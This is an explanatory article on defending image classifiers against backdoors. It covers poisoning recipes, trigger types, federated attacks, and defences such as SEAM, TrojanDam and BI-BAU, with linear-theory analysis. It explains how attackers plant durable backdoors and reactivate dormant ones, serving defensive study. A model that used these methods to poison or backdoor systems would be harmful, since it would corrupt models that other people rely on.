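# Defences against neural network backdoors using auxiliary out-of-distribution training data

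## What a backdoor is, and why defenders turn to unrelated data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network works as expected on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger, the network gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For these networks, the attacker's chosen answer is one of the listed classes, called the target class.

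*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with a classifier of US road signs, trained to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on signs without the sticker dropped by less than 1%, so the network would pass a customer's tests on ordinary photographs. Further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. When the researchers retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

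### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can reach the network through its training data or through the training process itself. In data poisoning, the attacker slips some doctored examples into the training set and leaves the victim to do the training. The usual recipe is to take a few images, stamp the trigger on them, change their labels to the target class and put them back. The victim's training then minimises two losses at once,

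$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(\tilde{x}), t),$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ the loss (a measure of how far an output is from its label), $\tilde{x}$ an image with the trigger and $t$ the target class. The two sums hardly compete, because the trigger marks out the images to which the second one applies. The dose can be tiny. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned examples to some 600,000 clean ones and obtained a backdoor in a face-recognition system that worked more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training data.

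Whoever runs the training process can tamper with it, whether they are a cloud contractor or someone who uploads trained models for others to download. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control. The attacker can rewrite the loss function, choose the training settings and, in some attacks, edit the finished weights directly. This matters when judging a defence because an attacker who writes the loss function can add a term that rewards surviving a defence they know about, while one who only supplies data has to hope that the backdoor is durable.

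Federated learning mixes the two situations. A server sends the current global model to a selection of clients (phones, say), each client trains it on private data and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$ and $\theta_i^t$ the weights that client $i$ returns, the next global model is

$$\theta^{t+1} = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \theta_i^t .$$

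The raw data never leave the clients, which protects the data's owners but also prevents the server from checking what a client trained on. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who compromises a few phones and controls the whole training process on those phones, but nothing on the others.

### The attacks that recur in this literature

The sticker on the stop sign is a patch attack, in which the trigger covers a small area of the image. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the version researchers usually test, a black-and-white 3×3-pixel square in one corner. A blended attack, introduced by Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture faintly into the first. In a reflection attack, the trigger looks like a reflection in a pane of glass. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced this attack,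 using many different reflections and leaving the labels of the doctored images unchanged.

A label-consistent attack also keeps every label plausible to a human inspector. When Turner and colleagues stamped the patch on correctly labelled images, the network could classify those images by their content and mostly ignored the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, so that the content was hard to classify and the patch was easier to learn.

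In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images of certain classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) built one by adding "cover" images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. A semantic attack uses a natural feature as the trigger, so the input needs no editing. The usual example is a network that classifies green cars as frogs. The edge-case attack of *Attack of the Tails* (2020) uses inputs that are easy to recognise but hardly occur in anyone's training or test data. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines livery, in a dataset with many aeroplanes but few or none from that company.

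### Two numbers

Researchers score both attacks and defences with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly (federated-learning papers call it main task accuracy). Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target class (backdoor accuracy, in the same papers). Inputs that belong to the target class anyway do not count towards the second figure, so that formally it is

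$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t\right],$$

with $T(x)$ for the input $x$ after the attacker has applied the trigger.

A defence has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high, and neither measure means much alone. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would have an attack success rate of only 10%, but its clean accuracy would also be 10%.

### What the defender has to work with

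The defender holds a network that may or may not contain a backdoor. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what such a person would ideally do, which is to minimise

$$\text{clean loss} - \text{backdoor loss},$$

in other words to keep the network right on ordinary images while making it as bad as possible at sending triggered images to the target class. The trouble is that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and so cannot compute the second term. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger. The ones that matter here look for some other training data that will raise the backdoor loss without anyone having to know what the backdoor is.

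Even a small set of clean, labelled images can be hard to get. Wei and colleagues make the common assumption that the defender has one. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes the same, and argues that anyone who uses a model will have some data to test it with. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls this unrealistic because end users often cannot access the training data. Its defence uses no labels and, in part of the work, no images from the original classes. A federated server has even less to work with. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server has no data of the kind its clients hold, as the system's privacy rules require.

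### Why more ordinary training often fails

A defender with some clean labelled images might fine-tune the network by training it further on them. But the network already classifies these images well, and each example changes the weights in proportion to its residual, the difference between its label and the network's current output. If the network gives a correctly labelled picture of a cat a 99% probability of being a cat, the residual for that class is 0.01, so the training step is small. Zhu, Tang and colleagues' main objection to fine-tuning is that the loss starts so low that the weights hardly change and the backdoor remains.

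Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested fine-tuning on a network with a blended backdoor. After 100 passes through a clean set one-twentieth the size of the original training data, attack success had fallen only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and most weights in the layer they examined had barely changed. Fine-tuning worked much better against a patch attack, reducing attack success from 93.79% to 1.70%. Across ten attacks, the average fell from 95.71% to 38.81%.

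Studies also disagree on which attacks best resist fine-tuning. In Pang and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline, the blended attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5.20%, while a label-consistent attack stayed at 97.14%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with their label-consistent attack falling to 10.76%. The two groups used different variants of the network and different clean images, so resistance to fine-tuning seems to depend as much on the set-up as on the type of trigger.

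A shortage of clean data does not fully explain why fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on all the clean images they had, and the backdoor loss stayed low for three of their four attacks, the exception being the patch attack. When they moved the weights further along the same straight line, the backdoor loss rose sharply with little harm to performance on clean images. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too soon, because too little error remained on the clean images to drive further updates.

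*Fine-Pruning* (2018) instead proposes that the neurons carrying the backdoor stay idle on clean inputs, so their gradients are close to zero and training on clean images barely changes them. If that is right, larger steps on the same images would not be enough, and the defender would need inputs that activate the idle neurons. The small-residual diagnosis suggests a different remedy, which is to use labels that disagree with the network.

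### Inputs from outside the task

In-distribution data are inputs of the kind that a network was trained to classify, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from outside that task. The usual illustration uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public collections of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones, including bottles, roses and keyboards. Each collection has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and no class appears in both, as *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a rose is therefore OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but in-distribution for one trained on CIFAR-100, so whether an input is OOD depends on the network's task as well as the input.

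Being out-of-distribution is also a matter of degree. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, classes CIFAR-100 as "near" CIFAR-10, because both show specific objects, and classes digits, textures and scenery as "far" from it. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that the bears and foxes in CIFAR-100 resemble the dogs and cats in CIFAR-10, and keeps only 50 of the 100 classes to avoid such overlaps. A defender who collects "unrelated" images may therefore get some that share many features with the main task.

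Dai and colleagues reason that triggered inputs are themselves OOD relative to the ordinary images of the target class. For example, if a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, that stop sign still looks unlike ordinary speed-limit signs. If the backdoor depends on how the network handles unusual inputs, then training on other unusual inputs may disrupt it.

Some evidence supports the premise. Tang and colleagues pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes in a traffic-sign task, and the backdoored networks still gave at least 98.7% of them the target label. The trigger evidently worked almost regardless of the rest of the image. Inside the network, triggered images also formed a group separate from the genuine members of the target class.

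But the premise is weaker for some attacks. Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack made triggered images much harder to tell from normal ones inside the network. The trigger sent 97% of images from the chosen class to the target label but only 12.1% of images from other classes, so the response depended on the content of the image. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) go further and design triggers to be in-distribution, such as sunglasses on a face. They argue that testing only with artificial patches can make a federated defence look more robust than it is.

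The step from premise to conclusion is also a guess until someone tests it. Two inputs can both be unusual without having anything else in common, and the definition of OOD doesn't guarantee that a network uses the same weights to process a photograph of a rose and a stop sign with a sticker.

### Two ingredients and four uses

A defender can choose the source of the inputs and their labels separately, though discussions of these defences often conflate the two. Random-label training gives inputs labels that are drawn at random or deliberately wrong. Labelling the cat picture "truck", for example, raises its residual from 0.01 to nearly 1, so the picture produces a large weight update even though it is in-distribution. An OOD image need not have a random label, and its residual is small if the defender labels it with whatever the network already predicts.

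The published methods differ in which images they use and whether they label them randomly. Zhu, Tang and colleagues put random labels on in-distribution images. Pang and colleagues can use OOD images but give them no random labels, and Dai and colleagues use OOD images with random labels. So a good result for one method is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Defenders have taken four approaches. The first is to erase and retrain. SEAM, by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, trains the suspect network on wrong labels until it loses both the main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the main task. The second is distillation, which Pang and colleagues use to train a partly re-initialised student network to imitate the suspect network's outputs on images without triggers. The third is to block the attack during federated training. In every round of TrojanDam, the server trains the global model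 on mislabelled OOD images so that the little-used weights where a backdoor would settle are already occupied. The fourth is to detect the attacker. In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server uses OOD images to plant a harmless backdoor of its own, then looks for clients whose updates preserve it, which suggests that they are planting another backdoor with the same target class.

These defences also need a source of information about the main task, because wrong labels and unrelated images don't teach a network to perform it. SEAM uses a small set of clean images with correct labels. In distillation, the student learns to classify from the suspect network's outputs on harmless images, and the defender has to trust that those images don't trigger the backdoor. In TrojanDam, the server replaces the clients' private images with a second set of OOD images, which Dai and colleagues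 call shadow data, and labels them with the global model's current predictions. BackdoorIndicator relies on the honest clients, who keep training the global model on their own data in every round.

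## The theory of erasing a backdoor with random labels

SEAM, the erase-and-retrain defence of Zhu, Tang and colleagues, relies on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses an earlier skill when it learns something new. Researchers who want one network to learn a series of tasks usually try to prevent this, but SEAM causes it on purpose and then retrains the network on its main task. Retraining could also restore the backdoor, so the theory has to explain why it should not.

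### The procedure

The defender needs the suspect network and two small sets of clean images with no image in common, one for forgetting and one for recovery. For CIFAR-10, the forgetting set was 0.1% of the size of the training data (50 images) and the recovery set 10% (5,000 images). The steps are:

1. Give each image in the forgetting set a label drawn at random from the classes it does not belong to.
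2. Train the network on these labels for one pass through the set.
3. Measure accuracy on the same images against their true labels. If it is below min(2/C, 0.6), where C is the number of classes, go to step 4. Otherwise draw new wrong labels and repeat, up to a fixed number of passes.
4. Train on the recovery set with correct labels until accuracy on that set exceeds 97% of the original network's accuracy, or until a second limit on passes runs out.

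With ten classes, forgetting stops once accuracy falls below 20%, which is twice the chance level. The threshold is capped at 60%, but the cap only matters with two or three classes, where twice chance would be 100% or 67%. Forgetting typically takes fewer than ten passes, and recovery takes at most 100.

Because the labels change on every pass, the network can't memorise a fixed wrong answer. Zhu, Tang and colleagues expect it to end up giving every label with similar probability. However, the random draw always leaves out the true class, so with ten classes the best fit is a probability of one-ninth for each wrong class and zero for the right one. A network that trained for long enough would therefore score below chance.

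### Treating the network as a linear model

To predict what this does to a trigger that the defender has never seen, the theory replaces the network with a simpler object. Near a given set of weights $w_0$, a small change in the weights changes the output approximately linearly:

$$f(x,w) \approx f(x,w_0) + \phi(x)\cdot(w-w_0), \qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w_0).$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ represents the input $x$ by the gradient of the output at $x$ with respect to the weights. Each entry is how much the output would change if one weight changed slightly. The inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ is called the neural tangent kernel. Training on $x'$ will also change the output at $x$ if this kernel is large, but not if it is zero.

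In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays constant throughout training. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) used this in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* to work out how a network's outputs evolve over a sequence of tasks. They take $w_0$ to be the weights before any training, whereas the SEAM analysis takes it to be the weights of the backdoored network, because it only needs to describe how the network changes from that point.

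The central formula takes three lines to derive. Let $X_F$ be the forgetting images, $y_F$ their new labels and $r = y_F - f(X_F)$ the residual. Suppose that training minimises squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on moving the weights. Under the linear approximation, the change in weights $\Delta$ then solves

$$\min_\Delta \; \|\phi(X_F)\Delta - r\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

which is ordinary ridge regression, with solution

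$$\Delta = \phi(X_F)^\top\left[\phi(X_F)\phi(X_F)^\top+\lambda I\right]^{-1} r .$$

The output at any other input $X$ moves by $\phi(X)\Delta$, that is, by

$$\phi(X)\,\phi(X_F)^\top\left[\phi(X_F)\phi(X_F)^\top+\lambda I\right]^{-1} r .$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The residual sets the size of the correction. The inverse matrix accounts for similarity among the forgetting images, so that near-duplicates do not count twice. The product $\phi(X)\phi(X_F)^\top$ then applies the correction to $X$ according to how much its gradient overlaps with those of the forgetting images. $X$ need not be in the training set, so it can be an image with a trigger.

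*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) defines "forgetting" on a set of inputs as the sum of the squared changes in the network's output. It also proves that forgetting cannot exceed the product of three terms: one for the spread of the old task's gradients, one for the size of the suitably weighted residual, and the squared cosine of the smallest angle between the old and new gradients. The network therefore forgets nothing if the residual is zero or the two sets of gradients are perpendicular. Since the result is only an upper bound, a small angle allows a lot of forgetting but does not guarantee it.

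Fine-tuning on correct labels fails because the network already classifies nearly all of the images correctly, which leaves the residual term small. Wrong labels make that term larger, but they don't change the angle, which depends on the images.

### Why the choice of images matters

A toy example with two weights and invented numbers shows how much depends on the angle between gradients. Suppose $\lambda=0$ and every gradient has length 1. An ordinary image has gradient (1, 0) and a triggered image has gradient (0.6, 0.8), so they share only some features. For a single training image with gradient $v$ and residual $r$, the formula reduces to $(\phi(X)\cdot v)\,r$.

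Suppose the defender trains on an OOD image with gradient (0.28, 0.96). The triggered output moves by

$$(0.6\times0.28+0.8\times0.96)\,r = 0.936r,$$

and the clean output by only 0.28r. This is better than training on the ordinary image itself, which would move the triggered output by 0.6r and the clean output by the full r. Now suppose the OOD image has gradient (0.8, −0.6) instead. The triggered output moves by (0.48 − 0.48)r = 0, while the clean output moves by 0.8r. The defender has damaged the main task and left the backdoor exactly where it was.

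Both images are equally outside the task, and a defender could not tell by looking at them which one is useful. An image is useful if its gradient resembles that of a triggered input.

The sign of the residual for the target-class score also matters. If the backdoored network already assigns the OOD image to the target class, a wrong label gives a residual of about −1, and training lowers the triggered image's score along with the OOD image's. If the network assigns the OOD image to some other class, a random wrong label will be the target class one time in nine (with ten classes). The residual then averages +1/9, so training tends to raise the triggered image's score slightly. On this account, random labels on OOD images therefore work best when the network already treats those images a little as though they carried the trigger.

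### Do wrong labels maximise forgetting?

In the SEAM analysis, Zhu, Tang and colleagues take the images as given and consider which labels to assign them. Their Theorem 4 states that random wrong labels maximise the residual, and therefore maximise forgetting at every input, triggered or clean. They conclude that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can do no better.

The argument about the residual supports using wrong labels but gives little reason to choose them at random. Any wrong label gives the true class a residual of nearly 1 in size, which is the maximum. Labelling every cat as a dog, for example, produces the same residual on the class "cat" as choosing among the nine wrong classes at random.

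The step from residual to forgetting is the problem, because the residuals of different images can cancel in the formula's weighted sum.

Take two classes, A and B, and two forgetting images with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network is certain that the first image is A and the second is B. The triggered image again has gradient (0.6, 0.8), and the network is certain that it is B, the target class. If the defender swaps both labels, the residuals for class A are −1 and +1. The triggered image's score for A changes by

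$$0.6\times(-1)+0.8\times(+1)=0.2,$$

and its score for B by −0.2. If the defender relabels only the second image, the residuals for class A are 0 and +1, and the two scores change by 0.8 and −0.8.

This example shows that Theorem 4 is false as stated. Compared with the single relabelling, swapping both labels doubles the squared residual but cuts the forgetting on each score from 0.64 to 0.04. After the swap, the triggered image still scores 0.8 for B and only 0.2 for A, so the backdoor works. The single relabelling reverses these scores and removes the backdoor.

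The proof in the paper's appendix proves only that wrong labels raise the upper and lower limits on forgetting, each of which is a fixed multiple of the squared residual. Forgetting itself need not increase when the limits do. In the example, the upper limit for each score is 2 after the swap and 1 after the single relabelling, while the actual values are 0.04 and 0.64.

The proof of the lower limit also assumes that $\phi(X)\phi(X_F)^\top$ is a symmetric matrix with no zero eigenvalues, but for one triggered image and many forgetting images, this matrix is a single row. Some non-zero residuals then produce no change, so the true lower limit is zero. The multi-class version of the proof also records each image's residual only for the class that the network predicted. In the swap, both residuals are therefore −1, even though one belongs to class A and the other to class B.

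Random wrong labels can still be a reasonable choice. With ten classes, the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, so cancellation as neat as in the two-class swap would be a coincidence. A defender who knows nothing about the trigger also has no way to work out a better labelling. However, the theory does not guarantee that this labelling disrupts an unknown backdoor more than any other.

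### The check on CIFAR-10

Zhu, Tang and colleagues tested the link between residual and forgetting on a VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier. They trained it on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,500 of which carried a polygon-shaped trigger. The network reached a clean accuracy of 92% and an attack success rate of 99%. They then ran the forgetting step ten times, starting from this network each time. Each run made one pass through 1,000 clean images in batches of 256, or about four weight updates. In the first run 100 of the images had wrong labels, in the second 200, and so on up to all 1,000.

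Clean accuracy and attack success both fell to nearly zero as the number of wrong labels rose, with attack success falling slightly faster. The final clean accuracy was below the 10% that guessing would give, as one would expect when the labels always exclude the right answer.

This is decent evidence that larger residuals cause more forgetting in practice, and that the forgetting extends to triggered images even though the training set contains none. However, the experiment covers only one network and one trigger, and varies only how many labels are wrong. Testing the maximisation claim would have required comparing different wrong labellings of the same images. The experiment also provides no evidence about OOD images, since all 1,000 images came from the main task.

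The gap between the two curves is also small, so training on random labels is far from selective. By the time it has removed the backdoor, the classifier no longer works either, and the defence depends on what happens during recovery.

### Why recovery should leave the backdoor behind

Theorem 5 applies the same formula to the second half of the procedure, with the scrambled network as the starting point and the recovery set as the training data. The network now forgets the scrambled behaviour, so more forgetting means more recovery. Under the theorem, the amount of forgetting at an input depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the gradients of the recovery images. The main task returns because the gradients of clean test images overlap heavily with those of the clean recovery images, while the backdoor stays forgotten because the gradients of triggered images, according to Zhu, Tang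 and colleagues, overlap little with them.

This is hard to reconcile with SEAM's forgetting step, which also uses clean images from the main task. If triggered images overlap too little with clean ones for recovery to affect how the model classifies them, then training on clean images with random labels should not have affected it either. If the overlap is large enough for forgetting to work, recovery can undo its effect.

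In the toy example, recovery completely undoes the forgetting. Training on the ordinary image with a wrong label moves the triggered output by 0.6r. Restoring the ordinary image's original output requires a residual of −r, which moves the triggered output by −0.6r, back to where it began. The same happens whenever $\lambda=0$, the gradients of the recovery images span those of the forgetting images, and the original network gave the correct output for all of them. The linear model then returns to its original weights, with the backdoor intact.

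The outcome is different when the forgetting image comes from outside the task:

| Gradient of the forgetting image | Triggered output after forgetting | Triggered output after recovery on the ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the ordinary image | 0.6r | 0 |
| (0.28, 0.96), OOD | 0.936r | 0.768r |
| (0.8, −0.6), OOD | 0 | −0.48r |

Recovery can reverse only the part of the change that lies along the clean gradients. The change from the first OOD image lies mostly in another direction, so most of its effect on the backdoor survives. This is the best theoretical reason for preferring OOD images to mislabelled ordinary ones, though the SEAM paper does not make this argument. As the last row shows, an unlucky choice of OOD image can leave the triggered output displaced opposite to the direction set by the residual, so that a label meant to weaken the backdoor strengthens it.

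SEAM works in many experiments with ordinary images, so the linear analysis must be incomplete. One reason may be that the two sets contain different images, whose gradients do not fully coincide in a network with millions of weights. Recovery also stops at 97% of the original accuracy, before the fit is exact. A probably more important reason is that a real network's gradients change as the defender destroys and restores its accuracy. Bennani and colleagues found that, in networks not wide enough for the theory, changes in the kernel made Orthogonal Gradient Descent, a training method designed to prevent forgetting, less effective. The linear approximation describes small movements around $w_0$, but SEAM moves the weights far enough to cut accuracy from 92% to almost nothing.

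Zhu, Tang and colleagues describe the result as partial unlearning. They say the backdoor remains dormant and that an adversary can reactivate it by getting enough triggered images into a later fine-tuning set.

### What complete removal would require

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear theory to define what it means to remove a backdoor completely rather than leave it dormant. It treats the backdoored network as having gone through three tasks in order: learning the main task, learning the backdoor and unlearning the backdoor. Removal is complete if the final network gives the same outputs as the network that had learned only the main task, on both clean and triggered images.

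The goal is for the repaired network to give a triggered picture of a cat the same label the clean network would have given it. This is stricter than a low attack success rate, which only measures how often triggered inputs get the target class. It also differs from the goal of SEAM's forgetting step, which tries to make the change in output as large as possible. Here the change must be exactly large enough to cancel the backdoor's effect.

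An attacker usually trains the main task and the backdoor together, whereas the theory assumes they are learned in sequence. The paper tests this assumption by training a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) on CIFAR-10 with a patch attack, once on both tasks jointly, once with the backdoor mostly first and once with the main task mostly first. All three models ended with similar clean accuracy and attack success. The test covers only the patch attack, where the two tasks already interfere little.

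From the definition, Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive two conditions on the unlearning data. Write $\theta_0$ for the initial weights, $\theta_c$ for the weights after the main task and $\theta_b$ for the weights after the backdoor. For every unlearning input $x_u$,

$$\phi(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \phi(x_u)\perp(\theta_c-\theta_0).$$

The gradient should lie along the direction in which the backdoor moved the weights, and at right angles to the direction in which the main task moved them. In the toy example, the ideal input has gradient (0, 1). Training on it moves the triggered output by 0.8r and leaves the clean output unchanged, so the clean output needs no recovery. The OOD image with gradient (0.28, 0.96) worked so well because it is close to this ideal.

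The paper calls these conditions necessary, but its proof does not establish that. The proof shows that the outputs on triggered images must return to their old values, then concludes that the weights must reverse their earlier changes. However, any other weight change with the same effect on those images would also satisfy the definition. The conditions are better read as ones that would suffice if the linear approximation held and the two tasks were perpendicular.

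A second proposition restates the recipe as a property that a defender can look for in inputs. A good unlearning input should behave like a triggered image, in that the clean network would classify it correctly but the backdoored network sends it to the target class.

The resulting defence, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), searches for small pixel changes to clean images that push the backdoored network towards the target class while keeping the original content recognisable. It then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels, using neither OOD images nor random labels. The correct labels produce large residuals because the network misclassifies the altered images. One version requires knowledge of the target class, and another only looks for changes that cause errors.

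To test whether any of the backdoor remained, the paper used a retuning attack, which fine-tunes the cleaned network on about ten clean images and one to five poisoned ones. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this raised average attack success back to between 45% and 78% for the five earlier defences tested. For BI-BAU without the target class, it was 12.48%, close to the 10.04% for an idealised defender who had the real trigger. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.32% to 84.18%. The comparison did not include SEAM.

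An ablation gives the geometric account some direct support. On four attacks, ordinary adversarial training reduced attack success to 5.32%, but retuning restored it to 65.67%. Adding only the terms that align the unlearning with the backdoor lowered attack success after retuning to 6.82%, whereas adding only the terms that protect the main task resulted in 74.62%.

The results still don't justify the word "complete". On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, retuning after the same version of BI-BAU raised the success rate of SIG, an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images unchanged, to 96.72%. The paper also used different learning rates and trade-off weights for the attacks whose features overlap most with the main task, but a real defender would not know which kind of attack they were facing.

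When the backdoor task and the main task overlap, no direction is both parallel to the backdoor and perpendicular to the main task, so in theory removing the backdoor will reduce accuracy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues built attacks to exploit this by training the network to give triggered images nearly the same internal features as genuine members of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced attack success to an average of 5.95%, but clean accuracy dropped by 17.61 percentage points, to about 75%.

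## Measurements of gradients, weights and activations during the defences

The linear theory predicts how much a defence should change a network's output, given the gradients. Several groups have studied what changes inside real networks, but they measured different quantities, often under the same name.

### Activation, gradient and weight change

Consider one neuron in the last layer before the output. Its activation $h$ is the number it produces for a given image. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds the result to the score for class $k$. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gives this class, and let $y_k$ be 1 if the image's label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the weight is

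$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h,$$

which is the activation times the residual, with the sign reversed. Each training step moves the weight a little way against its gradient, and the weight change is the sum of all these moves.

A large activation, gradient or weight change does not imply that the others are large. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on a cat picture and the network is already 99% sure of the label, the gradient of the neuron's weight to the class "cat" is only −0.05. A weight can have large gradients of opposite sign on two successive batches and end up where it started. A weight that moved a long way during training usually has a small gradient at the end, since training settles where gradients are small. Even a large weight change may have no effect on behaviour. Wei and colleagues point out that scaling up a layer's weights changes them a lot but hardly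 affects which class gets the top score.

Some of the terminology is also confusing. Dai and colleagues use "active neurons" to mean individual weights whose gradient exceeds 0.05, regardless of the activations. In *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), "activating" a backdoor means adding noise to the weights until the loss on clean images rises. Many of the resulting errors in a backdoored network are misclassifications into the target class, while a clean network's errors show no such concentration.

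### Trigger-activated change

None of these three quantities is specific to the backdoor. Trigger-activated change is, because it compares a neuron's activation on a triggered image with its activation on the same image without the trigger. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, with $\delta$ for the trigger,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_{l,i}(x) = f_{l,i}(x+\delta) - f_{l,i}(x),$$

averaged over many images. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, credit the measure to a 2022 paper by Zheng and colleagues. A defender cannot compute it without knowing the trigger, but a researcher who planted the backdoor can.

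The measure is most informative in the last layer before the output, known as the latent representation. Let $\hat{x}$ be the clean image's activations there, $a$ the average trigger-activated changes, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ the output weights and bias for class $k$. The triggered image's score for class $k$ is then roughly $w_k\cdot(\hat{x}+a)+b_k$, so the trigger raises the target class $t$ relative to the true class $y$ by

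$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot a .$$

A defence can reduce this product by shrinking $a$, so that the neurons respond less to the trigger, or by altering the output weights, so that the response no longer favours the target class.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean cat picture has activations (2, 0), the output weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "truck", and the trigger adds (0, 3) to the activations. The triggered picture scores 2 for cat and 3 for truck, so the attack works. If a defence shrinks the trigger's effect to (0, 1), the truck score falls to 1. If it halves the truck weights instead, the truck score falls to 1.5. The network classifies the picture as a cat in both cases, so the attack success rate is the same. But in the second case the neurons still respond to the trigger as before, and the backdoor would return if later training restored one weight.

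Iwahana and colleagues estimate trigger-activated change from clean images alone. For each class $k$ they find the shortest vector $s_k$ that, when added to the latent representation of every clean image, makes the network choose that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(\hat{x}_i+s_k)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\neq k .$$

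The reasoning is that backdoor training pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean data, so a shorter vector should be enough to push clean data across it. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the target class's vector was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes, while the next shortest was at most 0.55 standard deviations below average. In a clean network, the shortest vector was 1.48 standard deviations below average. The estimated vectors also correlated strongly, neuron by neuron, with the true trigger-activated changes.

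A backdoor can be hard to remove even after the neurons that respond to its trigger have been found. When Iwahana and colleagues used their estimates to prune a network with a patch backdoor, attack success fell from 100% to 37.74%, but fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images brought it back to 100%. Enough of the backdoor must have survived elsewhere for clean data to restore it. Their preferred method keeps the neurons and trains the network to give the correct label even with the estimated change added. This reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.71% to 2.43%.

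### Gradients after training on a mixture

TrojanDam is based on the claim that honest clients' updates won't overwrite a backdoor stored in redundant neurons, the weights that ordinary training on the main task rarely changes. Dai and colleagues support this with a federated learning experiment in which an attacker controlled one client in every round from round 800. At round 880, the attacker reached 66.4% backdoor accuracy with Neurotoxin, which in this run avoided only the 10% of weights that honest training changes most. Ordinary poisoned training reached less than half that accuracy.

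To find out whether OOD images could occupy these weights, Dai and colleagues left federated learning aside and trained a ResNet-18 in one place, on three alternative datasets of equal size:

- CIFAR-10 images only, with correct labels;
- CIFAR-100 images only, as OOD data;
- a mixture of the two, with random labels on the CIFAR-100 images.

They redrew the random labels at fixed intervals so that the network always had new ones to learn. After the same number of training steps in each case, they reset the stored gradients to zero and recomputed them on the same set of CIFAR-10 images.

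With either kind of image alone, most gradients were below 0.01 and few exceeded 0.02. Mixing the two kinds more than halved the number of weights with gradients below 0.0005. It also produced about 800 weights with a gradient of 0.07 and more than 200 with a gradient of 0.1, values that were almost absent from the other two networks.

Dai and colleagues also varied the number of OOD images, keeping the CIFAR-10 set fixed, and counted the weights with gradients above 0.05. With 1,000 OOD images, the count passed 140,000 after 100 rounds. This was the highest count for any size they tried, but only slightly more than 1% of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. After 30 rounds, however, the count with 1,000 images was only 20,000, less than half the count with 300. The smaller set might therefore be a better choice when the server's operator does not know when an attack will begin.

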